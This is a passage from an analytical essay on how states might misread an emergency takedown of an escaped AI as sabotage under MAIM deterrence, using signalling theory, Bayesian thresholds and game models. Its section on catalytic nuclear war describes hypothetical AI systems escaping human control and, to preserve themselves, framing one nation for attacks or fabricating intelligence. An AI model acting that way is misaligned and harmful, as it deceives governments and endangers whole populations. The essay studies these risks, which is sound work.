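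The political scientist James Fearon argues, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence. He argues that even a country with a large lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power whose forces were properly prepared. If B had nuclear weapons and its leaders agreed with Fearon, they could feel less vulnerable, treat the loss of a cluster as an expensive setback, and take time to investigate. Mueller adds in another chapter that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever it can really do. If B's leaders had spent years saying that national survival depended on winning the AI race, they might find it hard to wait.

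### Why A's word would not be enough

Governments could avoid many crises if they told each other the truth and believed what they heard. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains that they often can't because each has private information, such as how strong its army is or what it would fight for, and may gain by misrepresenting it.

In his model, one state decides how much to take from another, and the other can announce beforehand what it would fight to keep. A state loses nothing by making a tough announcement, so if tough announcements made the first state take less, every state would make them, including those that would never fight. The first state knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement and takes as much as it would have without it.

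A's claim of an emergency has the same weakness. If B retaliated less whenever an attacker claimed to be stopping an AI from escaping, every saboteur would make that claim. B would then have to start ignoring it, even when A was telling the truth.

Fearon gives an example from the weeks before the First World War. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but Germany's foreign secretary had predicted three days earlier that there would be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to sound tough, so such statements did little to change their minds.

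Evidence would be more persuasive than a statement, but A might not want to share it. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's leaders knew that their forces were better than the Russians believed, and would have preferred a compromise to a war. But if they had explained how they planned to win, they might have lost their advantage. A's best evidence of an escape might come from spies or from access to computers inside B's laboratory. Releasing it could expose A's source and would confirm that A had been inside B's network before the cluster went down.

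Fearon argues that a signal can inform an opponent about a state's willingness to fight only if its cost might deter a less determined state from sending it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for breaking. They can also sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilizing troops.

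Politicians seem to respond to both kinds of signal. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Tying hands and sinking costs both affected how these decision makers, and the general public, judged a country's resolve.

A needs to show B that the takedown was an emergency response more than it needs to prove its resolve. To do that, it has to take a step that would hurt a saboteur much more than an emergency responder, such as giving up the lead it gained from the operation. Mobilizing troops after the takedown would show B that A was ready to fight, but a determined saboteur would be ready too. The mobilization might even convince B that the attack on the cluster was the start of a war.

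A's reputation would also affect how B interpreted A's behavior. Mueller warns that foreign audiences can almost always find actions or words that fit their suspicions, and that they usually trust actions over words when the two conflict. The most conspicuous action B would see is A's attack.

### When B would retaliate

B could err by leaving sabotage unanswered, which might invite more, or by retaliating against a genuine emergency measure, which could start a needless conflict, perhaps while an AI system was still loose.

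Let *q* now be the probability B assigns to the act being a genuine emergency takedown. Let *L* be how much worse off B is if it leaves sabotage unanswered than if it retaliates, and let *W* be how much worse off B is if it retaliates against a genuine emergency takedown than if it holds back. B's expected loss from choosing wrongly is *qW* if it retaliates and (1 − *q*)*L* if it holds back. B therefore retaliates when *qW* < (1 − *q*)*L*, or equivalently when *q* < *L*/(*L* + *W*).

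Suppose *L* is 60 and *W* is 40 (invented numbers). The threshold is then 60/100, or 0.6. If years of rivalry have left B with a *q* of 0.3, B's expected loss is 12 if it retaliates and 42 if it holds back, so it retaliates.

New evidence changes *q* only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability of an emergency divided by the probability of sabotage. B starts with odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. To apply Bayes' rule, B multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the evidence is in a genuine emergency than in sabotage.

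If the evidence is equally likely in both cases, the multiplier is 1 and *q* stays at 0.3. B could learn a great deal about which cluster A hit and how without getting closer to knowing why. Evidence that is four times as likely in a genuine emergency raises the odds to about 1.71 and *q* to about 0.63. B then holds back, but only narrowly, because the expected loss is about 22 if it holds back and about 25 if it retaliates.

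The table shows how much depends on B's starting point, with the threshold still at 0.6.

| How many times likelier the evidence is in a genuine emergency | B starts at *q* = 0.3 | B starts at *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30, retaliates | 0.10, retaliates |
| 2 | 0.46, retaliates | 0.18, retaliates |
| 4 | 0.63, holds back | 0.31, retaliates |
| 10 | 0.81, holds back | 0.53, retaliates |
| 20 | 0.90, holds back | 0.69, holds back |

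If B starts with a *q* of 0.3, it will hold back only if it sees evidence at least 3.5 times as likely in a genuine emergency as in a disarming strike. If *q* starts at 0.1, the evidence must be at least 13.5 times as likely. A history of covert sabotage could therefore do much of its harm before any emergency begins, by lowering B's starting *q*.

The threshold also depends on how B sees the race. If its leaders think falling behind would threaten the country's survival, *L* might be 90, which raises the threshold to about 0.69. Evidence four times more likely in an emergency would then no longer be enough to persuade them to hold back. If they trust nuclear deterrence to protect them, *L* might be only 20, which lowers the threshold to about 0.33. From a starting point of 0.3, fairly weak evidence would then be enough.

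In reality, B has more than two options. It could also protest, demand proof or respond mildly while it investigates. Waiting makes sense if better evidence is likely to arrive soon, but much less sense if B thinks the attack on the cluster began a larger disarming strike that will hit its armed forces next.

A could make this worse by trying to protect itself. If A expects B to retaliate even against a genuine takedown, A has a reason to disable some of B's cyber or missile forces at the same time. A might see this as a precaution, but B would then be right that A was removing B's ability to fight back.

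### A crisis that neither government started

In the example so far, A admits that it disabled the cluster. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) instead considers crises that an AI system sets off by itself. A catalytic nuclear war is one that a third party triggers between two nuclear-armed states. Strategists have usually imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear power, an ally of one side or a terrorist group. Panda suggests that it could be an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own computing power and keeps running without human involvement.

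The system could start or worsen a crisis between nuclear powers without touching a nuclear weapon or aiming for a war. In one of Panda's scenarios, two nuclear powers are competing to regulate AI and computing power, and their efforts begin to threaten the infrastructure the system runs on. A crisis between them would help it survive, so it attacks one and makes the other look responsible. In another scenario, the system poses online as an independent analyst with a perfect record on one country's missiles. During a crisis, it publishes fabricated evidence that the country has moved warheads to a forward base, and the country's rival raises its alert level.

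A similar deception could cause a takedown. If an AI system planted convincing evidence that another system had escaped from B's cluster, A might disable the cluster in good faith. B's engineers would find that nothing had escaped, and A's explanation would look like an invented excuse.

If nobody claims responsibility for an attack, B has to consider that no government may have been behind it. Retaliating against A would then be a mistake, just as it would be after a genuine takedown. Suppose B puts the chance of a takedown at 0.3 and the chance that an AI system acted alone at 0.35. If retaliation would be equally harmful in both cases, B should hold back, because the two chances add up to 0.65, which is above the threshold of 0.6. But once governments reason this way, saboteurs can use a rogue AI as a new excuse for their attacks.

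Threats of retaliation might not restrain the system either. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence requires an opponent that can perceive threats, weigh costs and change its behavior to avoid punishment, and that a highly capable AI outside human control may not respond this way. Still, a system that depends on data centers and electricity could lose both in a nuclear war. It might have more reason to provoke a limited crisis than a full-scale war, although it could misjudge how far the crisis would escalate.

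Panda presents these as scenarios to consider and acknowledges that how plausible they are depends on what one assumes about the system's goals and infrastructure. The agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal is only a partial precedent, because it was not paying for its own computing power or trying to set two countries against each other.

Finding the system might not end the crisis. Panda warns that frightened officials who cannot say for certain who is behind the system may decide that their adversary controls it.

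## Does the threat of sabotage make conflict more likely?

A standing threat of sabotage could lead to conflict in two ways. State A might misjudge what state B was doing and attack a harmless project. Or B might continue despite the threat, leaving A to choose between attacking and letting its deterrence policy fail. Critics of MAIM think both are likely. Hendrycks and Khoja have answered several of them, usually arguing that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and that MAIM gives states a way to manage it.

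### No clear threshold

Nuclear powers know what would trigger retaliation, because a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that AI development has no equally clear trigger. They describe a "salami slicing" problem, in which a state advances in steps so small that none seems worth fighting over.

B may already have taken the first small steps. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is arguably starting to speed up its own development, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

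Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND thought that without a clear threshold for danger, A would be constantly suspicious. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes their 2025 warning that each side would study the other's AI program "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If A can't tell when the danger will arrive, waiting for certainty might mean waiting too long, so A may act on an ambiguous sign.

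Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ambiguity can deter, as it seems to deter cyberattacks on the American power grid. Delaney similarly points out that nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nothing would happen.

These examples support the claim that ambiguity can restrain B, but they are less informative about A. When an aircraft crosses a border, both sides can usually see that it has, and only the response is uncertain. Under MAIM, A would also have to work out whether B had done anything that called for a response. Regular talks about red lines, which Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, would help, but A would still be interpreting incomplete evidence about a gradual process.

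Gradual progress could also make A less anxious. In his newer essay, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. He thinks leaders will notice this and feel less tempted to attack. But he accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality. A's readiness to attack would be most dangerous if B's progress was gradual but A's leaders believed a sudden leap was coming.

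### What A can see of B's progress

Even a precise threshold would be of little use if A couldn't tell whether B had crossed it, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A would naturally watch B's chips, computing power and data centers, because they are large and fairly easy to count, but Arnold thinks they could be misleading, since a new algorithm, model architecture or way of learning from data might matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American rivals. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

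A government could overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud service. They might also miss a new architecture that put China ahead. Arnold argues that a fearful government would worry more about missing a breakthrough, because its rival could then dominate it permanently.

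False alarms could outnumber real threats even if A's intelligence was good. To use invented numbers, suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and A's agencies detect 90 percent of real bids but wrongly flag 10 percent of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would correctly flag 45 of the 50 real bids and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 ordinary projects. If A attacked every project it flagged, about two thirds of its attacks would hit ordinary projects.

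B's leaders could make the same calculation. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side reasons that its rival will attack if the rival suspects a breakthrough, and concludes that it should attack first. B would also have a reason to hide its progress or spread false information to make its AI look weaker. Spying could add to the risk of conflict, because A needs much the same access to monitor a laboratory as to steal from it, and B could not be sure which A was doing.

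Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this uncertainty and point out that MAIM includes inspections. But their reply doesn't address B's incentive to hide its work, which grows if A has announced that it will attack a project that looks too advanced.

It is also unclear how A would get the inspections. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give A the leverage to demand them. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that this is circular. A needs inspections to know whether B has crossed the red line, but it can only get them by threatening to attack if B crosses the line. Abecassis thinks A would have to threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to dangerous AI. He says this appears to be unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail. A could instead treat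 a refusal of inspections as the red line, because a refusal is easy to see, but it would then be threatening to attack projects it knew very little about.

### Would A carry out the threat?

A threat deters B only if B believes it. Mazarr doubts that B would, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage has limits too. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to the last good version. Even Stuxnet, the best-known success of covert sabotage, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

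A might also be afraid to act. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders could decide to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as evidence that vague red lines work. But if the threat deters cyberattacks on the American power grid, it might also deter cyberattacks on American AI projects. The example supports their point about ambiguity but weakens their case that China would carry out sabotage.

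It is unclear whether the US government would count an AI cluster as critical infrastructure. Delaney warns that AI is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim might see more hostility in an attack than the attacker intended.

Current norms are another obstacle. Governments treat training an AI model as normal and legitimate, and a missile strike on a data center as unacceptable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless. But they say either country might accept some risk of nuclear war to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be especially likely if a rival's best AI systems were visibly improving themselves at an explosive rate.

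The main reply to these doubts is that A could use the escalation ladder to show gradually that it was serious. Abecassis accepts that this might help. Delaney thinks it would be particularly useful for China, which has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

The ladder helps only if B draws the right conclusion early. If B is certain that A will act, it has a strong reason to stop. If B is certain that A won't act, and is right, the race continues without an attack. Conflict is most likely when B expects A to back down but A has privately decided not to. The first few rungs are supposed to correct B's mistake, but covert attacks don't warn B well.

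### Does B lose anything by pressing on?

Even if B believes the threat, it might not stop. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting an AI program is about as bad for a state as suffering a successful attack on it, because the state loses the program either way. If B continued, it would at least have a chance of winning.

In the earlier calculation, B's decision depended partly on *K*, the value of what it would give up by trying. Rehman and his colleagues in effect claim that *K* is close to zero. If so, B would try even with a 1 percent chance of winning.

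That would be a strong objection if MAIM required B to give up AI altogether. But Hendrycks and Khoja want to aim the threat at especially risky work, above all a recursion. B could stop that work and keep its data centers, its commercial services and most of its research, all of which an attack might destroy, so *K* could be large. The objection still has some force if B thinks its ordinary AI business would be worthless in a world its rival dominated.

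Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project like B's rather than defeat it, and doubts that a delay is enough to deter a state that believes it is competing for world domination. A quantitative model from 2026 supports him. It estimates how much later the United States or China would reach superintelligence if an enemy destroyed a given share of its computing hardware. The delay is typically about one to five years, and never more than three when the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

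This is because computing power is growing so fast. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that B has 100 units of hardware and is on course to double its total every year. A destroys 90 units, but B keeps adding new ones as planned. Right after the attack, B is more than three years behind where it would have been. A year later it has added 100 units and has 110 instead of 200, which puts it about ten months behind. After two years it has 310 instead of 400 and is less than five months behind.

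B could recover faster by taking the surviving chips from other users and giving them to its leading laboratory. In the model, this almost cancelled the effect of some extensive attacks. After some milder ones, the leading laboratory ended up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

The model assumes that B would keep racing despite the attacks, and it covers only the destruction of hardware, so it can't be used to judge whether cyberattacks or economic pressure would deter B. But it does suggest that A would have to attack repeatedly to preserve a stalemate for long by armed force, and each new attack would risk starting a war.

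In an emergency takedown, by contrast, A needs to eliminate one dangerous system, and if it succeeds, it has no reason to stop B from rebuilding. A short delay might be enough for A, even though it would be a failure for a saboteur.

### A recursion too fast to interrupt

MAIM's most specific red line is an intelligence recursion. Abecassis thinks waiting for one leaves A almost no margin for error, because B might need very little time to go from acceptable uses of AI, such as autonomous software development, to something decisive, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. A would have to discover the recursion, agree on a response and carry it out within that time.

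If A needed two months to discover a recursion, one to decide and one to act, it would finish two months before the end of a six-month recursion. But a three-week recursion would end while A was still gathering evidence. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack arrived could probably block it. A late response might therefore achieve nothing, which gives A a reason to act before the recursion begins.

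A foreign government would find it hard to base a red line on the abilities that make recursive self-improvement possible. Developers do not need to train a model for AI research, because a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers often misjudge how capable their next model will be, and they can add to its abilities after training. The foreign government would have to make the same predictions from abroad.

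The main reply is that a recursion would probably last for months or years. Delaney adds that if AI progress is too slow, the leading country may never gain a decisive advantage, so its rival has no need to attack. If progress is too fast, the rival may be taken by surprise. MAIM applies to the speeds in between, which Delaney thinks would give China time to react unless a large, unexpected breakthrough disrupted the trend.

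Hendrycks and Khoja treat an earlier red line as a fallback, but Abecassis wants one regardless. He suggests that states monitor the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, both of which are easier to observe than research inside a lab. This would prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, but it would also delay some of its benefits.

An earlier red line would solve much of the timing problem but make A's motives harder to read. If A attacks during a recursion, it can at least point to a process that might be about to escape human control. If it attacks a half-finished chip factory, B's engineers will find no dangerous system, and B will more easily believe that A wanted to hold back B's industry.

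### When only missiles are left

Cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, depend on weak security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect security to improve. A state-backed project could use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software, and better surveillance could make it harder for foreign agents to get inside. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, A could threaten B only with missiles.

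In their example of how this could go wrong, B starts hiding its most advanced work. A's analysts then mistakenly conclude that B is training a powerful new system in a particular data center, and A fires on the data center to uphold its policy. This could happen even if most states still had good cyber options, because one frightened government without them would be enough.

A Chinese missile strike on the American mainland could also look like the start of a nuclear war, even if China meant only to destroy a few buildings. Delaney notes that China apparently cannot strike the mainland with long-range missiles that the United States would know were not nuclear. American officials might have to decide how to respond before the missiles landed.

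AI may help attackers at least as much as defenders, in which case cyberattacks would remain available. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that the balance is still unknown. But they note that states have carried out few severe and well-targeted cyberattacks, even during wars, so A's cyber options may already be weaker than MAIM assumes.

MAIM's answer is for states to avoid protections that would force their rivals to rely on missiles. Delaney lists a limit on cybersecurity among the policies a supporter of MAIM might favor. This makes sense as a way to keep conflicts small, but B would have to leave its most valuable technology exposed to a rival. Criminals and terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep powerful AI away from them. B's leaders would probably improve their security as the technology became more valuable, which would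 make this objection stronger over time.

The same applies to emergencies. If A could not remotely shut down an escaped system running on B's cluster, it would have to persuade B to do so or destroy the cluster by force. The better B's security was, the more likely A's safety measure would be an armed attack.

### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025, Delaney put a number on the forecast that MAIM will restrain AI development. The estimate treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, although the same reasoning could apply to other pairs of rivals. It has three premises:

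- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- If so, China will attack, and will delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- If that happens too, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.252, or about 25 percent. Delaney describes this as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. But the premise that China will attack already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, on Delaney's figures. The 25 percent is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then backs down.

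The figures also imply probabilities for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

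Delaney doesn't estimate the probability of war, but the most worrying of the four outcomes is the 17 percent one, in which China has done serious damage and the United States has refused to give way. Even then, they might avoid a war, for example if the United States moved its AI development underground and carried on. Delaney thinks escalation would be more likely if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, and less likely if China offered to slow down as well.

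The calculation omits an important case, in which American leaders take the threat seriously and never race for superintelligence. MAIM would then have succeeded without an attack. Delaney mentions this possibility, but the estimate would count it as a failure because China would not have delayed anything by attacking.

Delaney calls the premises "largely independent". The figures can be multiplied even if the premises are not independent, provided each figure already assumes the earlier premises, which the wording suggests. But independence matters if the last 60 percent is a general estimate of American willingness to back down. Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate, so attacks would tend to happen when the United States looked ready to compromise.

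Suppose that, once China fears losing its power, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down if attacked. China attacks and causes a six-month delay 80 percent of the time if the United States would back down, but only 30 percent of the time if it would fight. The overall chance of such an attack is still 60 percent (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3). But the chance that China causes the delay and the United States backs down rises from 25 to about 34 percent, while the chance that China causes the delay and the United States does not back down falls from 17 to about 8 percent.

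This improvement depends on China judging American intentions correctly. If it can't, it will attack just as often when the United States is ready to fight, and the figures return to 25 and 17. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes. Lowering each of the three probabilities by ten points gives 15 percent, and raising each by ten gives 39. Delaney offers the figures as personal judgments, and they are more useful for showing where people disagree than as a forecast.

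### Is the race to blame?

Several replies depend on the claim that states would sabotage one another's AI projects with or without MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja even say that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and do not cooperate. If they are right, agreed rules could only help.

Burdette and Demelash think the danger is smaller. They examined three scenarios and found that the probability of a preventive war over AGI was low in absolute terms. Another version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. If the risk starts low, announcing a policy of sabotage may raise it, because governments would then plan for attacks they might otherwise never have considered.

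One reason for the low risk is that many leaders do not take superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss it as science fiction. They note that this complacency may lead states to underestimate the danger of rogue AI, but may also make a preventive war less likely. MAIM, however, requires leaders to take superintelligence seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that it works only if the main participants already believe in it. A campaign to convince governments that a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival could make them more careful with their own projects, but also more willing to attack a rival's.

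Burdette and Demelash also found that a preventive attack was relatively more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. MAIM is mostly about the second kind of attacker, a state that fears being left behind. If the leader is the more likely attacker, its claim of an emergency would be especially hard to believe. Suppose A already had AGI and B was about to catch up. Disabling B's cluster would protect A's monopoly even if A was responding to a real emergency.

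Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think both deterrence and an AI race threaten nuclear escalation, and they say they cannot determine which is worse. Formal models can make the assumptions behind such comparisons explicit, as *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does for the race to AGI, but they do not provide the probabilities needed to settle them.

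### An emergency under a standing threat

Suppose the race would make A and B just as suspicious of each other without MAIM as with it. A system then escapes in B, and A wants to disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja explain in their reply why B would distrust A anyway. They do not show that A's earlier threats would make no difference, and those threats could matter in several ways.

The argument about ambiguity, for example, concerns choices that B can make, such as not starting a recursion because it isn't sure what A would tolerate. Once a system has escaped, there is no decision left for the threat to influence. A then needs B to understand exactly why A is acting, and a long-standing policy of keeping its red lines vague would make that harder.

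Because MAIM uses mild sabotage as a warning, B's leaders might also think that A had disabled the cluster to make them abandon their AI program. If they refused to give in to what they saw as coercion, they could retaliate over a demand that A had never made.

The threat of sabotage could also lead B to hide a loss of control over an AI system. B might want foreign help to contain the system, but under MAIM, admitting the problem would confirm that its project was dangerous and give its rivals grounds to attack. B might therefore try to contain the system alone. If it failed, A would learn of the escape later, with less time to consult B and fewer options short of force.

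But MAIM could prevent some emergencies. If the threat persuades B not to start a recursion, B avoids the situation in which a loss of control may be most likely. The threat could also slow AI development and give researchers more time to make systems safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states under a deterrence regime might instead train their AI systems to prevail over rivals, which would make those systems more inclined to seek power. They consider the overall effect on safety unclear.

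The comparison depends on *e*, the chance of a real emergency in which A disables a system in B, and *r*, the chance that B retaliates if that happens. The risk of conflict from emergencies is *e* × *r*. Suppose that without MAIM *e* is 10 percent and *r* is 30 percent, which makes the risk 3 percent. If MAIM halves *e* to 5 percent but raises *r* to 50 percent, the risk falls to 2.5 percent. If it raises *r* to 70 percent instead, the risk rises to 3.5 percent. These numbers are invented too, but they show that MAIM could prevent half of all emergencies and still make conflict more likely.

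How much *r* rose would depend largely on whether A had a history of covert sabotage. Some critics would drop the threat of sabotage altogether. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI ecosystem more resilient.

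## What do game models and crisis exercises show?

The dispute over MAIM rests mostly on argument and personal estimates, but researchers have also built game models and run crisis exercises. Game models calculate what two states with certain aims would do, so their results follow from assumptions about what each state wants. In the exercises, people play officials in an invented crisis and make their own choices, although the organizers decide what the crisis is and how it can end.

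### A prisoner's dilemma over sabotage

In the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians at RAND developed in 1950, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray each other.

In a June 2026 paper for RAND, Root models the United States and China as countries whose economies grow most if they cooperate. But in the model, sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does (its dominant strategy), so both sabotage.

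The following table shows how this can happen, using invented numbers that are not Root's. Each country starts with 10, gains 2 by sabotaging its rival and loses 8 if its rival sabotages it. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B leaves A alone | B sabotages A |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B alone** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **A sabotages B** | 12, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B holds back, A gets 12 by sabotaging B and 10 by holding back too. If B sabotages A, A gets 4 by sabotaging B and 2 by holding back. A therefore sabotages B in both cases. B reasons the same way, so each gets 4 instead of the 10 they would each get if both held back.

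This result depends on the gain of 2. If an operation also cost the saboteur 3, for example in lost trade, neither country would start. Sabotage is a prisoner's dilemma only if *G*, the value of setting the rival back, is greater than *C*, the cost of the operation. A single-shot game also leaves out much of *C*, because both countries choose once and neither can retaliate afterwards. Critics who think that states would be too afraid to carry out MAIM's threats are disputing that *G* is greater than *C*.

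If sabotaging A is B's best choice whatever A does (a dominant strategy), B has no reason to care why its cluster went down, so A's explanation of the takedown is also useless. A's claim of an emergency can help only if B prefers to hold back when it trusts A to do the same.

Root then makes the game more realistic by adding "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough in one version and pre-emptive strikes in another. Both additions make competition and instability worse. If a breakthrough could produce a decisive weapon, the 12 in the table might become 50 and the 2 might become −50, so leaving a rival alone would be much riskier. If either side could strike first, waiting would also be risky.

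More surprisingly, Root finds that repeated play makes the race to AGI less stable, although repeating a prisoner's dilemma often makes cooperation possible. In the table, a country that breaks a truce gains 2 once but then gets 4 instead of 10 in every later round. That loss is enough to keep the truce if there is always at least a 25 percent chance of another round. One possible reason for Root's result is that the race might end with a winner whom nobody can punish.

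In the last version, both countries face a growing risk of catastrophe from misuse, misalignment or the spread of AGI, which could lead them to cooperate on nonproliferation. Hendrycks and Khoja use some of the same dangers to justify threatening a rival's project. Whether these dangers favor cooperation or sabotage depends partly on whether sabotage would remove them. An agreement looks better if A's project is as risky as B's, because disabling B's cluster would leave A with much of the original problem. But if B is far more reckless than A, the same fear could lead A to attack.

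### The choice to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents another RAND model, in which two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate, which means putting less effort into reducing risk. The model does not include sabotage as an option.

In the model, exactly one country gets AGI first. Let *F* be the value of coming first and *S* the value of coming second. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss *M*, which represents dangers such as an uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

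A country that accelerates while its rival stays careful raises its expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*F* − *S*), before subtracting *M*. If this gain is larger than *M*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, in which each country does what it expects the other to do.

If *F* is 100, *S* is 20 and *x* is 0.3 (again, invented numbers), the gain from accelerating alone is 16. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared cost is below 16 and when it is above 16.

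| | *M* = 10 | *M* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| It is careful and its rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

When *M* is 10, a country is tempted to accelerate even if it is sure its rival will be careful, because 66 is more than 60. When *M* is 25, the temptation disappears, but in both columns the country accelerates if it expects its rival to.

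That last result depends on assuming that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once B has accelerated, A can't make the world any safer by being careful. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two reckless projects were more dangerous than one. In this example, if the second project added more than 16 to the shared cost, A would do better to stay careful even if B accelerated.

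The model represents separately the two motives that are hard to tell apart after a takedown. *M* includes the danger that AGI will escape control, and *F* − *S* is the value of beating a rival to AGI. But both countries have the same information about these numbers and interpret it in the same way, so neither has to guess what the other fears. Abraham and colleagues leave differing perceptions and private information for later work, though these are the source of B's difficulty after a takedown.

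In a second version, the countries invest in rounds, earning ordinary returns from their progress, until one of them develops AGI and the game ends. If each commits to a single pace, the truce is weakest when AGI seems close, which is also when A would be most worried about both B's lead and an escape. With *M* at 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving in any given round, a country will stay careful alongside a careful rival if this earns it at least 0.67 more per round in ordinary returns than accelerating alone would. With a 50 percent chance, it must earn at least 6 more.

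If the countries can react to each other's past behavior, they can use a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both stay careful until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Abraham and colleagues note that this punishment works only if each country can detect when the other has accelerated.

A truce on sabotage could work the same way, but both sides would need to be able to tell sabotage from a safety measure. Suppose A disables B's cluster to stop an AI from escaping, and B counts this as a violation. Under a grim trigger, they would sabotage each other from then on, although neither wanted to end the truce. A more forgiving rule would let the truce survive the mistake, but it would also let A get away with some real sabotage.

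### An attack from an unknown source

RAND's exercise about a global cyberattack used a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Smith and colleagues ran it four times, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president.

The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure such as water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries reported similar attacks. Participants had to recommend a response without being told who was responsible. The table shows the responses they favored for each suspect.

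| Suspected attacker | Response participants favored | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

Participants recognized that they could not do all of this at once. If they mobilized forces near Taiwan and then learned that an AI agent was responsible, they would need urgent help from a government they had just threatened.

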